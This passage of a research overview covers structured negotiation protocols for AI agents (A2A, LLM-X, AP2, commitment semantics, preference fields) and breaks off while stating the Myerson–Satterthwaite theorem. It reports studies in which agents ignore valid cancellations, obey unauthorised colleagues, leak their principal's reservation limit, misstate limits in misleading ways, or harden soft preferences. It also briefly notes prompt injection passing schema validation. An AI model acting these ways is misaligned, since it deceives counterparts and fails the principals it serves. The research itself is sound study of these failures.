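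On average, o3 took 47.2 percent of the gain as a buyer and 77.0 percent as a seller, the highest shares in both roles. It also had the highest deal rates, at 98.0 percent as a buyer and 95.6 percent as a seller. When selling, it opened at about three times its minimum and then conceded quickly, while the other models opened at about twice theirs. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer. It took only 24.3 percent of the gain, and its deal rate of 86.4 percent was the lowest of any buyer.

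The records also showed that in the 200 listings where no price could suit both sides, GPT-4.1 sold to o3 below its own minimum 11.5 percent of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so 9.5 percent of the time. All of those acceptances were valid messages. Bergemann and colleagues think the stronger buyer pressured the weaker sellers. The pressure could have come from o3's offers or its prose, but the tournament can't show which because agents always had both. For the same reason, it can't show whether separating offers from messages helped agents read their counterparts more accurately.

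Separating offers from wording made training easier, because software could reward a model for the deals it struck. Bergemann and colleagues first trained two small Qwen3 models on examples of negotiation, which roughly doubled their share of the gain but lowered their deal rate. Further training by trial and error restored the deal rate but reversed part of the increase in their share.

### Envelopes that a gateway inspects

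In the tournament, one simulator ran both agents, but companies that don't share software need a common format for their messages. In *LLM-X*, Lorenzoni, Alencar and Cowan (2026) propose an exchange in which every message has an envelope and a payload. The envelope records an identifier, the time, the sender, the recipients and how long the message remains valid. The payload holds the offer and names its schema, the published list of fields that the payload must contain. A gateway checks each message against its schema before delivering it.

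One agent opens a round with a call for proposals, and the others respond with offers. Acceptances and rejections refer to the identifier of the original message. LLM-X also has a separate message type that only confirms delivery, whereas a prose reply such as "Got it, thanks so much!" can look like agreement.

The agents in Lorenzoni and colleagues' tests were Python scripts, although the researchers describe the tests as an evaluation of negotiation between language models. In the longest run, 12 scripts sent 9,672 offers over 12 hours, with an average delay of about 6 milliseconds per round. In the two-minute runs under the strictest policy, no agent accepted any offer. These results suggest that the exchange can handle the message traffic. They don't show whether a language model would fill in the fields correctly or what it would infer from them.

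Lorenzoni and colleagues also list schema validation as a defence against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for a model in the text it reads. Validation can stop a malformed message, but an instruction hidden inside a valid text field would pass.

### How A2A carries an offer

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is an open standard for passing work between agents that different organisations run. Google released it in April 2025. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) reports that the protocol's developers froze version 1.0 on March 12, 2026, and that the project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation on August 17.

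An A2A message consists of one or more parts, and each part holds text, raw file data, a link or structured data. As the software library *a2a-protocol-types 0.4.1* documents, the name of the field shows which kind it is. The clinic's agent could send its question and its offer together (the offer is shortened here):

```json
{
  "parts": [
    {"text": "Would two weeks be possible?"},
    {"data": {"type": "counter_offer",
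              "offer_id": "C-1",
              "terms": {"delivery_days": 14}}}
  ]
}
```

The manufacturer's software can then pass the data to its validator and decide separately what to do with the text. The structure does not ensure that the data and the text agree.

The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lists negotiation among its goals, but only in the sense of agreeing whether to exchange text, files or structured data. The protocol tracks work as tasks, which have nine possible states, including "working", "input required", "completed" and "rejected". None of these states describes an offer. A completed task could have ended in a purchase or in a decision not to buy.

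The similar names could mislead a developer. If the manufacturer turns down C-1 by marking the whole task as rejected, the clinic can't make a better offer in the same task, because A2A treats that state as final and the task accepts no more messages. A negotiation protocol built on A2A would have to keep the task open and record each offer's status in the structured data.

A2A allows such additions through extensions, which an agent declares in its public profile. AION's *what are extensions* explains that an extension can require a particular schema for structured data. Two companies could therefore use the clinic's offer format without changing A2A itself, but only if both adopted it.

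### A bargaining schema for A2A

Albayaydh and Zhao wrote a schema for typed negotiation messages. An offer contains the sender's proposed share of each issue, from 0 to 1, along with a turn number and a deadline. An acceptance has to identify the offer it accepts, and an agent that leaves has to give a reason code. A validator between the agents sends back messages that break the rules.

One rule requires the two sides' most recent claims to sum to no more than 1 on each issue. Suppose two firms are dividing 100 units and the first claims 0.8 of them. The second would like 0.6, but 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4, so the validator rejects its counter-offer. If x₁ is the first claim, the second must satisfy

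x₂ ≤ 1 − x₁.

Here that allows the second firm to claim at most 0.2, which the first firm had already left for it. Every legal counter-offer therefore gives the first firm at least as much as it demanded. If the first firm had claimed everything, the second could have claimed nothing. Read literally, the rule prevents bargaining, because firms that disagree over the split make claims that add up to more than 1.

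Offers in this schema list only the sender's share, so the limit of 0 to 1 already stops a single proposal from allocating more than 100 percent of an issue. If the rule is meant to do the same, it is redundant.

A milder problem comes from the rule that an agent may not offer itself a strictly worse deal two turns in a row without a reason code. Albayaydh and Zhao want to catch confused agents, but a buyer that raises its price from $180 to $185 and then to $190 is making ordinary concessions and would still have to explain them.

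The schema is also limited to offers that divide something between the parties. It can express 60 percent of a stock of goods, but a delivery time of 14 days would need a different kind of field.

Albayaydh and Zhao tested their design on two issues of 100 units each. One agent valued each unit of A at 2 and each unit of B at 1, and the other agent had the opposite values. If the first agent receives *a* units of A and *b* units of B, the joint value is

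2a + b + (100 − a) + 2(100 − b) = 300 + a − b.

The best outcome is 400, with all of A going to the first agent and all of B to the second. Splitting both issues evenly gives 300, or 75 percent of the best. Each row of the table covers 30 trials, with the same model on both sides.

| Model | Condition | Agreements | Average joint value when agreed, as share of best | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
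| Llama 3.1 8B | Free conversation | 90% (about 97% after the audit) | 75.3% | 0.102 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Typed messages | 100% | 75.8% | 0.152 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Typed messages and validator | 100% | 78.2% | 0.083 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Free conversation | 93.3% | 76.1% | 0.093 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Typed messages | 100% | 83.5% | 0.066 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Typed messages and validator | 100% | 82.8% | 0.058 |

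After the audit, the smaller model's gain in agreements was about one trial in 30. Its deals still averaged close to the 75 percent that an even split would give, but individual deals varied widely with typed messages and no validator. The larger model did better with typed messages, and 83.5 percent corresponds to an outcome such as 67 units of A and 33 of B. Perhaps listing the issues separately made the trade easier to see.

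Albayaydh and Zhao regard the validator's effect on the spread of outcomes as their most robust finding. The evidence is convincing for the smaller model, whose standard deviation fell from 0.152 to 0.083. For the larger model it fell from 0.066 to 0.058, which could easily be chance with 30 trials. Their paper leaves the validator's code to a supplement and doesn't say how often the validator intervened, so it alone doesn't show whether the trials enforced the rule about claims as it was written. Both models are weak by current standards.

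### Draft standards for commerce

A2CN (Agent-to-Agent Commercial Negotiation) is a draft protocol for the layer that A2A does not specify. According to Tech and Business' *New Protocol Enables AI Agents to Negotiate Commercial Deals Autonomously*, it covers checking an agent's mandate, managing a session, exchanging offers and recording the transaction. The MACH Alliance prototype used A2A to carry messages and A2CN version 0.2.0 to make offers and counter-offers, accept them or walk away. That version is marked as not for production. The prototype's developers tested their messages against a saved example and did not claim that the prototype would work with other developers' A2CN software.

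*AGTP-Commerce* (Hood, 2026) covers recording a sale but not negotiating its price. The selling agent publishes a signed price list. Buyers cannot negotiate these prices when they make a request, but two companies can agree on other prices beforehand. The buyer's agent sends its request with a budget signed by its principal. The seller checks the budget, picks the matching price and drafts a transaction record. The buyer adds its own signature, and the record goes into a log that neither side can later alter.

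This prevents wrong inferences about the price based on style, because the buyer's manner doesn't affect it. But the seller can see in the budget field the most that the agent may spend on the request. That does little harm when prices are fixed, but if a protocol let the seller choose its price after reading the field, the seller could base that price on the buyer's limit.

AGTP-Commerce is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the body that standardises internet protocols. One person submitted it, and it has informational status and expires on December 30, 2026. Other proposals include *Concordia Protocol*, which replaces free text with machine-readable terms, and *A202 MCP Server*, which describes typed objects for an agent's authority and a state machine for each negotiation. There is no settled standard, so two companies that want structured offers have to agree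 on a format first.

### When the prose and the fields disagree

Suppose C-1 specifies delivery in 14 days, but the text beside it reads, "Three weeks would be fine too." The parties need a rule for such conflicts, and the sensible one is that the fields alone determine what the clinic has offered. If the manufacturer accepts C-1, it owes delivery in 14 days. If it wants 21 days, it has to make a counter-offer.

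pier39's *nash.v1*, a protocol for shoppers' agents that bargain with online merchants, adopts the opposite rule. The merchant's reply text is the authoritative offer, and no field states the current price. Any agent that can hold a conversation can use this design, but it also has to work out from prose which prices are on offer.

A rule that favours the fields settles the terms, but the manufacturer's agent can still read the text. If the clinic's agent writes that three weeks would be fine, the manufacturer has learned something it can use. A merely courteous sentence may have a similar effect without conveying any information. Tone made some difference in the restyling test even though readers could see the structured offers.

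A dishonest seller could also exploit the rule by promising free installation in the text and omitting it from the fields. A buyer's agent that relied on the text would then accept an offer without installation. The buyer's software can reduce this risk by showing the agent the terms from the fields just before it accepts, and by ignoring any promise that appears only in the text.

Prose can also get into the structured offer. Designers often include a "notes" or "reason" field for anything the other fields don't cover. If the clinic's agent fills it with "So sorry to be a nuisance about the date!", the offer carries the agent's tone again and still passes validation, because the field contains valid text. The `make_offer` tool in the tournament also left room for prose in its side-offer field. The scoring counted only the price, so it ignored anything an agent promised there.

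These fields can leak facts as well as tone. The MACH Alliance's buyer had to keep its $94 ceiling secret, but it also explained its offers in prose. An automated test searched outgoing messages for private figures. It compared numeric values rather than exact text because the model had written one private figure as "9.168k" and once in full-width digits, the wide numerals used in East Asian typesetting. Such a test can find a number in any format its designers anticipate, but it wouldn't catch a hint like "we have a little room on price."

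A safer design replaces free text with a fixed list of reasons, such as "price_too_high" or "delivery_too_late". The schema by Albayaydh and Zhao includes a reason code but doesn't list the permitted ones. The manufacturer still learns from "delivery_too_late" which issue is blocking the deal, but it learns the same thing whether the agent is polite or curt. The clinic can no longer mention something the list doesn't cover, such as a loading bay that closes at noon. The two sides would have to add a field for it or leave it for people to arrange after the deal.

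## When a message commits the principal

If the manufacturer accepts C-1, both companies' software changes the offer's status from open to accepted. What each company then owes depends on the protocol, even though the JSON could be identical in each one. In one protocol, acceptance might oblige the clinic to pay $8,000 at once. In another, the clinic might owe nothing until the monitors arrive. In a third, "accepted" might mean only that the two sides will now draw up a contract.

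The same gap exists before anyone accepts. C-1 expires at 17:00 on October 12, but the manufacturer can rely on it until then only if the protocol forbids the clinic from withdrawing it early. A protocol therefore has to define what each type of message changes, and for whom. Early designs defined messages by the sender's state of mind, while later ones used the obligations the sender takes on by sending them.

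### Messages defined by beliefs and intentions

KQML (Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language) dates from the early 1990s. Each message starts with a *performative*, a dialogue act such as "tell" or "ask-if". For years these labels had no formal meaning. Labrou and Finin, in *Semantics and Conversations for an Agent Communication Language*, supplied one by describing what each agent must believe, know, want or intend before and after a message. When agent A tells agent B that X is true, the core of the definition is

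before sending: Bel(A, X)

after B processes it: Know(B, Bel(A, X)).

Suppose the clinic's agent tells the manufacturer's agent that the clinic needs the monitors in 14 days. The clinic's agent has used "tell" correctly only if it believes this. The manufacturer's agent then knows that the clinic's agent holds this belief, but the belief may be false.

Of the five performatives that Labrou and Finin work through, "advertise" is the closest to a promise. An agent uses it to announce that it will process a certain kind of message if it receives one. Labrou and Finin describe this as a commitment, but their formal definition contains only an intention to process the message, which the agent can drop without owing anybody anything. "Processing" also means only that the agent passes the message to the relevant code, which might handle it badly.

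FIPA ACL, a later standard from the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, took a similar approach. According to Liu (2026) in *The Civilization Framework*, it standardised 22 kinds of message, each with formal preconditions and an intended effect. In 1998, Munindar Singh objected that nobody can test whether an agent complies with such a standard, because outsiders can't inspect its private mental states. Liu also blames the decline of these languages on their heavy shared vocabularies and poor fit with the web.

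The objection is weaker when one company runs both agents and can inspect their data. For Labrou and Finin, an agent believes whatever is true or provable in its knowledge base, which a developer can check. But the clinic is unlikely to let a supplier inspect its systems, and a language model has no comparable list of beliefs that even its owner could check.

Such definitions also make tone relevant to what a message means. If "propose" means that the sender intends to buy, the manufacturer's agent has to judge whether the clinic's agent really intends to buy. A hesitant sentence then looks like evidence that it doesn't, and the manufacturer is again guessing what the clinic wants.

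### A debt that both sides can check

Singh's alternative, as Liu describes it, was to define messages by the public commitments they create. Researchers write a *social commitment* as

C(debtor, creditor, condition, result),

which means that the debtor owes the creditor the result once the condition holds. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, use the same four parts for promises that a chat assistant makes to its users.

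For the clinic's order, a sensible protocol would create two commitments when the manufacturer accepts C-1:

C(manufacturer, clinic, C-1 accepted, deliver 40 monitors within 14 days)

C(clinic, manufacturer, 40 monitors delivered, pay $8,000, or $7,600 if they are late).

C-1 has no field for the payment date, so the protocol has to supply one. Suppose it allows 30 days from delivery. The clinic's commitment to pay could then develop as follows.

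| Recorded event | What happens to the clinic's commitment to pay |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer accepts C-1 | *Creation*: the commitment exists, but the clinic doesn't owe the money yet |
| The carrier records delivery of all 40 monitors | *Activation*: the clinic now owes $8,000, or $7,600 if the delivery was late |
| The bank confirms the payment | *Discharge*: the clinic has done what it promised |
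| The manufacturer gives up its claim to the money | *Release*: the clinic no longer has to pay |
| The clinic withdraws from the order | *Cancellation*: the clinic owes whatever the protocol prescribes for backing out |
| Thirty days pass without payment | *Violation*: the clinic has broken its commitment |

Only the manufacturer can release the clinic from its commitment, because the manufacturer is the one giving something up. If the clinic wants to withdraw, it must cancel, and the protocol can replace the old commitment with a new one, such as paying a $400 fee. Without a rule like that, the clinic breaks its promise by cancelling.

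A release also covers only one commitment. If the manufacturer released the clinic from paying, it would still owe the clinic 40 monitors. To call off the whole order, each company has to release the other.

### What tone can and cannot change

The state of a commitment depends only on the recorded events. Once the manufacturer accepts C-1, it owes delivery in 14 days, whether the clinic's agent was courteous or curt. A restyling test that measured what each company owed would find no effect, because the calculation doesn't use the message text.

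This holds only if software can register the events without interpreting prose, as it can with typed acceptances. Events outside the conversation need a record that both companies trust, such as the carrier's delivery scan.

Liu proposes that each side keep its own permanent record of commitments, and that both sides sign any judgement that changes one. That would make it hard for either company to deny an acceptance later. The experiment in Liu's paper tested whether a model gives too much weight to the first claim it receives, so it provides no evidence on how well these records work.

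The clinic's commitments establish what it will pay, but not whether it cares more about delivery or the warranty. The late-delivery condition gives a hint, but the clinic might lose far more from a delay than it would recover through the agreed price cut. Commitments can therefore prevent mistakes about obligations, but the manufacturer's agent could still draw a wrong conclusion about the clinic's priorities from a polite sentence.

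### Whose promise it is

Every commitment needs a debtor, and the agent that sent the message is poorly suited to be one because it may stop running minutes after the deal and has no money of its own. Liu argues that responsibility has to end with a person or company that outlasts the agent, and notes that American law on electronic transactions already treats such software as "a tool of the person". The clinic therefore owes the money for its order.

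The clinic owes the money only if its agent had authority to place the order, which the "from" field in C-1 can't prove. To check that authority, the manufacturer needs a *mandate*, a machine-readable record of what the clinic has authorised its agent to agree to.

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is an open standard for such records. It was announced in September 2025, according to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*. Google has since given it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body known for its work on passkeys. Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026) reports that members from Mastercard and Visa chair the working group that will develop it. The specification is still at version 0.2. According to The Paypers' *Google donates the Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance*, this version added support for purchases an agent makes while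 the buyer is absent.

### What an AP2 mandate contains

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines one mandate for what the agent may buy and another for how it may pay. If the agent is to act alone, each mandate starts *open*, as a set of limits. It becomes *closed* when it refers to a specific order.

| Mandate | Contents while open | Contents once closed | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
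| Checkout Mandate | Permitted merchants, acceptable items and quantities | The order that the merchant signed, and a hash of it | The merchant |
| Payment Mandate | Limits on the amount, total budget, payees, payment methods and payment dates | The payee, amount, payment method and the same hash | The company that holds the buyer's payment details, the payment network if there is one, and the merchant's payment processor |

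The hash is a short code that software computes from the order. If anyone changed the order afterwards, the code would no longer match.

When the clinic's purchasing manager is present, the manufacturer signs the final order and she approves both closed mandates on a secure screen, which AP2 calls a trusted surface. When she expects to be away, she approves open mandates in advance, which include her agent's public key. The agent negotiates, receives the signed order, and then signs the closed mandates with the matching private key. Whoever checks the purchase can trace the agent's signature back to the manager's approval and compare the order with her limits.

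Suppose she has authorised 40 monitors from this manufacturer for at most $8,400. An order for $8,000 passes the payment check. If the manufacturer's agent persuades the clinic's agent to agree to $8,600, the check fails. AP2 requires deterministic code to do the checking and bars language models from the trusted surface, so an agent can't extend its authority by sounding confident.

In one arrangement that AP2 allows, the company that supplies the agent signs on the manager's behalf after she consents. The manufacturer then has to trust that company. The specification requires the company to prevent the agent from accessing the signing key, since an agent with the key could approve its own purchases.

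The agent also drafts the mandate, after working out what the manager wants. AP2 leaves this step out of its scope. If the agent misunderstood her, the only safeguard is her own careful reading of the screen before she approves the mandate.

By signing the order, the merchant signals that it will supply the goods, so signatures can identify both parties with obligations under the deal. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which AP2 is meant to work with, also requires businesses to include their signature in the checkout response.

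### What AP2 leaves out about bargaining

AP2 does not define offers, counter-offers or rejections of terms. A separate commerce protocol handles everything before the signed order. The clinic could bargain through typed messages such as C-1 and use AP2 only at the end, to prove that its agent had authority to accept the final terms.

The standard limits also omit much of what the clinic is bargaining over. They include one for the payment date but none for the delivery date or the warranty. AP2 lets developers add new limits if they publish the fields and the rule for evaluating them. The manufacturer's software would also have to support the new limit, because AP2 treats any unknown limit as a failed check. Without that support, the order might have to go back to the manager for direct approval.

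A mandate limits which deals an agent may make but doesn't rank the deals it allows. The clinic's agent could stay within its authority and still make a bad purchase, such as paying $8,390 for slow delivery and a long warranty that nobody wanted. The manager would pay more for speed, but her limits don't include that preference.

Even the amount limit can be misread. AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines the maximum as a whole number of cents, but the short example beside the definition gives it as 100.50. If one company's software read the field in cents and the other's in dollars, their limits would differ by a factor of 100.

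The amount limit is also sensitive. It goes to the companies that handle the payment, so an ordinary merchant need not see it. But AP2 allows one company to play several roles, and a manufacturer that processes its own payments could learn that the clinic would have paid $8,400. By then the manufacturer has signed at $8,000, but it could ask for more next time.

Neither mandate has a field for cancelling a commitment or releasing a party from one. AP2 can help prove that the clinic authorised an order, but the companies need other rules for cancelling it.

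### Models that drop promises and keep cancelled ones

A language model may mishandle a commitment even when it is clearly on record. Wei and colleagues tested this in a simulated workplace chat where a team shares one assistant. In a typical episode, Alice asks the assistant to book a room called Maple once the meeting agenda is final, and it promises to do so. Later, someone cancels the request. When the agenda becomes final, the assistant has to decide whether to book the room.

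The promise has the same wording whoever cancels, and the right response follows from a rule about who may release the assistant:

people who may release = {the creditor} ∪ {anyone the creditor named} ∪ {anyone the operator's policy allows}.

The assistant made its promise to Alice, so she can release it from that promise. A colleague can do so only if she asked him to decide, and her manager can do so only if the policy allows it.

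Wei and colleagues built 15 situations that varied in who spoke and how. They crossed these with two operator policies, two delays, eight tasks and three wordings, for 1,440 episodes. They used two of the tasks for development and reported results on the 1,080 episodes from the other six. They tested six models.

The assistants made two opposite mistakes. After the requester directly cancelled a task, Qwen3.5-9B still carried it out in 69 percent of runs. It typically acknowledged the cancellation ("Understood. I won't book Maple for Friday.") and then made the booking a few turns later. The larger Qwen3.8-27B and gpt-6.1-sol never did this. But when an ordinary colleague told them to drop the task and the operator had given no rule, they dropped it in 89 and 83 percent of runs, respectively.

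The colleague did not cause all of those dropped promises. Qwen3.8-27B also failed to act in 31 percent of runs where nobody had cancelled, and gpt-6.1-sol in 17 percent. A faulty task partly explains these failures, because it asked the assistant to post an announcement but did not supply the text.

Wei and colleagues then tried two remedies. The first was a *policy* paragraph instructing the assistant to accept cancellations only from the requester or someone she named, and to check any others with her. The second was a *ledger* in which the assistant could record its promises and their current status, and which was displayed after every message. The table gives percentages of runs. The last three columns cover direct and indirect cancellations by people or bots with no right to release the assistant from its promise. In those columns, the rate at which the model dropped promises that nobody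 had cancelled has been subtracted.

| Model | Kept a released promise: no remedy | Policy | Ledger | Dropped a promise wrongly: no remedy | Policy | Ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 67 | 62 | 6 | 9 | 7 | 67 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 4 | 8 | 0 | 33 | −4 | 48 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 53 | 43 | 4 | 11 | −1 | 55 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 25 | 24 | −3 | −11 | 16 |
| gpt-6-luna | 21 | 49 | 0 | 22 | −3 | 31 |
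| gpt-6.1-sol | 0 | 0 | not tested | 11 | −16 | not tested |

The policy mostly stopped the larger models from obeying the wrong person. It did little to help the smaller models that had lost track of a genuine cancellation, and gpt-6-luna kept released promises more often with the policy than without it. The comparison isn't exact, because the policy column for wrongly dropped promises also includes cancellations by a manager, which Wei and colleagues judged to have no single right answer when there was no policy.

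In four of the five models that used it, the ledger nearly eliminated the mistake of keeping promises they should have dropped, but it made them more likely to drop valid ones. They recorded invalid cancellations as valid in 42 to 85 percent of the relevant runs and then followed their own faulty records.

gpt-6-luna's overall accuracy rose from 49 percent with the policy alone to 83 percent with both remedies. The other four models improved by 4 to 10 points, with overlapping intervals. Combining the remedies makes sense because a model needs to know both who may release a promise and whether that person has done so.

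A record of commitments that omits cancellations can be worse than no record. Wei and colleagues displayed each open promise and its creditor but didn't update the display after a cancellation. Gemma kept released promises in 74 percent of runs, compared with 53 percent without the display. Adding a line that recorded valid releases reduced this to 32 percent. A register of commitments therefore needs a status for each commitment that changes when the creditor releases the debtor.

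The models also often revived a promise after the requester had cancelled it, if a colleague then told them to go ahead. Without a policy, five of the six models did this in 67 to 100 percent of runs, while gpt-6.1-sol did so in 8 percent.

All six models were also less likely to obey an indirect cancellation, such as "looks like we won't need a room after all", than a direct instruction not to book. The indirect sentence differs in tone and is also less definite, so this result can't separate the effect of tone from the effect of content.

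These rates may not carry over to negotiation. The assistants served one team, the speakers were all legitimate colleagues, and nobody was bargaining. Extended reasoning was also off in most runs. When Wei and colleagues turned it on for two smaller models, those models kept fewer promises they had been released from, but dropped more promises because of what the wrong person said.

The same mistakes could still happen between companies. Suppose the manufacturer owes the clinic delivery in 14 days. The manufacturer's agent might treat the deadline as cancelled if the clinic's receptionist writes, "No rush on the monitors, honestly!" Software can prevent this by changing the deadline only when it receives a typed release that names the commitment and is signed by someone the clinic has authorised to give up its rights. Permission to buy monitors wouldn't be enough. The agent can still respond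 to the receptionist's remark by asking the clinic whether it wants to send a release.

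## Stating preferences and limits as fields

C-1 doesn't show whether the clinic would pay $220 or accept a shorter warranty to keep the 14-day delivery date. The clinic may have asked for 14 days because late monitors would keep a ward closed, or because its agent opens every negotiation by asking for two weeks.

The clinic could state its priorities in a separate message, which nobody can accept because it proposes no deal:

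```json
{
  "type": "preferences",
  "from": "clinic",
  "ranges": {
    "unit_price_usd": [180, 220],
    "delivery_weeks": [2, 6],
    "warranty_years": [1, 3]
  },
  "limits": {"warranty_years": {"min": 1}},
  "ranking": ["delivery_weeks", "unit_price_usd", "warranty_years"],
  "weights": {"delivery_weeks": 0.5, "unit_price_usd": 0.3,
              "warranty_years": 0.2},
  "conditional": [
    {"when": {"delivery_weeks": {"over": 4}},
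     "top_priority": "unit_price_usd"}
  ]
}
```

A *hard limit* rules out any package that violates it. Here the clinic refuses any warranty shorter than a year, however cheap or fast the monitors are. Stating this limit in the offer helps the other side avoid pointless offers, whereas the limits in a mandate show what the agent has authority to sign. The clinic has left out its reservation value, which applies to the package as a whole.

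The ranking lists the issues in order of importance, and the weights show how much they differ in importance. Another clinic with weights of 0.9, 0.06 and 0.04 would publish the same ranking as this one.

A *conditional preference* depends on the value of another term. If delivery takes more than four weeks, this clinic has to rent monitors in the meantime, and price becomes its main concern. Unlike the late-delivery condition in C-1, which changes what the clinic pays, this condition changes how much price matters to the clinic. A plain weighted sum can't represent that, so the scores below leave it out.

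### What a wrong guess costs both sides

The clinic's weights can now go into the additive formula, with each term scored from 0 to 1. Suppose the manufacturer's weights are 0.6 for price, 0.2 for delivery and 0.2 for warranty, and that the two sides want opposite ends of every range. Then

U(clinic) = 0.3 × (220 − price)/40 + 0.5 × (6 − weeks)/4 + 0.2 × (years − 1)/2

U(manufacturer) = 0.6 × (price − 180)/40 + 0.2 × (weeks − 2)/4 + 0.2 × (3 − years)/2.

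| Package | Clinic's score | Manufacturer's score |
|---|---|---|
| A: $180, 6 weeks, 2 years | 0.3 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.40 | 0.6 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.30 |
| B: $220, 2 weeks, 2 years | 0.3 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.60 | 0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.70 |

If the manufacturer misreads the clinic's courtesy and offers A, both sides do worse than they would with B. The two sides' scores add up to 1.30 under B, the highest possible total in these ranges, and 0.70 under A, the lowest.

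The weights also show that receiving the monitors a week earlier is worth $16.67 per monitor to the clinic and costs the manufacturer the equivalent of $3.33, so any surcharge between those figures leaves both better off. The ranking alone would have been enough to find this trade. Four weeks of delivery matter more to the clinic than $40 of price, so a week must be worth more than $10 to it.

That reasoning works only because the message includes the ranges. If prices could run from $150 to $250, the same clinic would rank price first, since a $100 difference would matter more to it than four weeks. A field that contains only "delivery: high priority" can therefore mislead even when the sender is honest.

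Readers in Li and colleagues' restyling test correctly named the other side's top priority about half the time. A truthful ranking of priorities would have given them the answer regardless of the tone of the message. The remaining difficulties are getting the right ranking from the principal and giving the principal a reason to reveal it.

### From a principal's wishes to numbers

A purchasing manager is unlikely to think in weights. Suppose she tells her agent, "Price matters, obviously, but we really are waiting on these monitors," and the agent records 0.5 for price and 0.3 for delivery. With those weights, A scores 0.60 and B scores 0.40, so the clinic's agent would now choose A, the worse deal. A validator would accept the weights because they are well-formed and add up to 1.

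Asking her about trades is safer than asking about importance. If she says that she would pay about $17 more per monitor to have them a week sooner, that fixes the ratio between the two weights at roughly 0.5 to 0.3. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) describes a longer interview, in which a language model takes a person through eight phases of preparation and asks about preferences, boundaries and past experiences. The model is instructed not to suggest outcomes, and a second model must approve each message before the person sees it. The interview prepares people for mediation, but a similar one could fill in the clinic's fields.

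Some questions only come up during bargaining. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that had a written description of a user's preferences with agents that had to ask a simulated user. Over 11,200 runs with seven games and eight models, the side that could consult its user earned 13.7 percent more on average. The gain was 7.0 percent when the user gave real answers only before bargaining began.

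These gains may have little to do with better knowledge of priorities. They were largest in a game about one price (35.8 percent) and a game about splitting $100 (25.9 percent). Consulting the user made no significant difference in the two games most like the clinic's negotiation, where both sides could gain by trading items they valued differently. Agents with a user also opened more aggressively on average, which is a simpler explanation for the higher earnings.

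Pan and colleagues also describe *preference hardening*, in which an agent presents its user's soft preference to the other side as a fixed constraint. In the clinic's message, this would mean putting two weeks under "limits" when it belongs under "ranking". A manufacturer that needs 16 days might then give up on a sale the clinic would have accepted. An agent can make the same mistake in prose, but when limits are fields, software that filters out packages beyond them would act on the mistake automatically.

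### What happens to a disclosed limit

A field for the reservation value would be easy to add, but filling it in would be risky. *The current state of automated negotiation theory* (2020) explains that if an agent knows which packages the other side would accept, it can look among them for the one it likes best. Suppose the clinic would reject any package scoring below 0.40. A manufacturer that knew this and the clinic's weights could propose $220, delivery in 2.8 weeks and a one-year warranty. That package would score exactly 0.40 for the clinic and 0.84 for the manufacturer. The clinic's score would be a third lower than under B.

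In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) measured how much an agent loses by disclosing its principal's limit to a scripted opponent in negotiations over things like refunds, bills and deposits. A careful rule-based agent scored 0.70 on a scale where 0 is the principal's limit and 1 is the best result a faithful agent could get. Adding one sentence that stated the limit reduced the score to 0.00. This is a worst case, because the opponent is scripted to offer exactly the disclosed limit and hold it. Two language models lost about 0.3 in the same test, counting only negotiations that reached a deal both with and without the added sentence.

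Agents often reveal the principal's limit without being told to. Liu tested 17 open-weight models, none of them among the strongest available, and they stated the limit to the other side in 2 to 80 percent of episodes, depending on the model. Sixteen of the 17 revealed the limit more often than they accepted terms beyond it.

Language models don't always exploit a limit as the script does. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), pairs of agents haggled over cheap groceries for up to six rounds, each sending a message and a price in every round. The buyer did better when only the seller knew both limits. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 70.1 percent of the gain as an uninformed buyer and 31.8 percent as an informed one, and the other four models showed the same pattern. The informed agents tended to concede towards the ambitious prices that the uninformed ones proposed.

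That result depends on the bargaining rules and the models. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, tested ten models in negotiations over a single price. When the seller made one offer that the buyer could only accept or reject, sellers in every model gained more if the exact limits were revealed than if the only information revealed was that a deal was possible. GPT-5.1's share as a seller rose from 68.8 to 97.3 percent of the gain in completed deals. When the negotiation had six messages, GPT-5.1's share fell to 74.5 percent, but Grok 4.7 still took 98.7 percent.

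Training may also remove the protection. Miceli-Barone and colleagues found that training agents on profit made them better bargainers and less honest. The clinic can't tell which kind of agent it will face, so it has good reason to leave its reservation value out of any message the manufacturer will see.

### Why a stated preference may be false

Neither company can inspect the other's priorities, so either could distort its figures. Suppose their software sets the surcharge for faster delivery halfway between the manufacturer's stated cost of saving a week and the clinic's stated value for it. With honest figures of $3.33 and $16.67, the surcharge is $10 per monitor for each week saved. If the manufacturer claims a cost of $15, the surcharge rises to $15.83 and its profit from faster delivery nearly doubles. If it claims $20, the software rejects faster delivery because the stated cost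 exceeds the value, and both companies lose a trade that would have helped them. The manufacturer has to choose its figure without knowing which will happen.

Agents behave much as one would expect given this incentive. In Miceli-Barone and colleagues' study, a judge model rated how truthful informed agents were about their own limits, from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (full helpfulness). The agents averaged between 1.0 and 1.3 for every model, close to the rating for misleading but technically true claims. The agents stated their limits in prose, not in preference fields.

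### What the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem rules out

The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, from 1983, shows that better rules can't entirely solve this problem. It concerns a buyer and a seller of one item, each with a private value for it, who can't be sure in advance that a trade would benefit both. A mechanism is any set of rules that turns what they report into a decision about whether they trade and at what price. The theorem says that no mechanism can have all of these properties:

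- neither side can gain by misreporting its value (*incentive compatibility*);
- neither side expects to lose by taking part (*individual rationality*);
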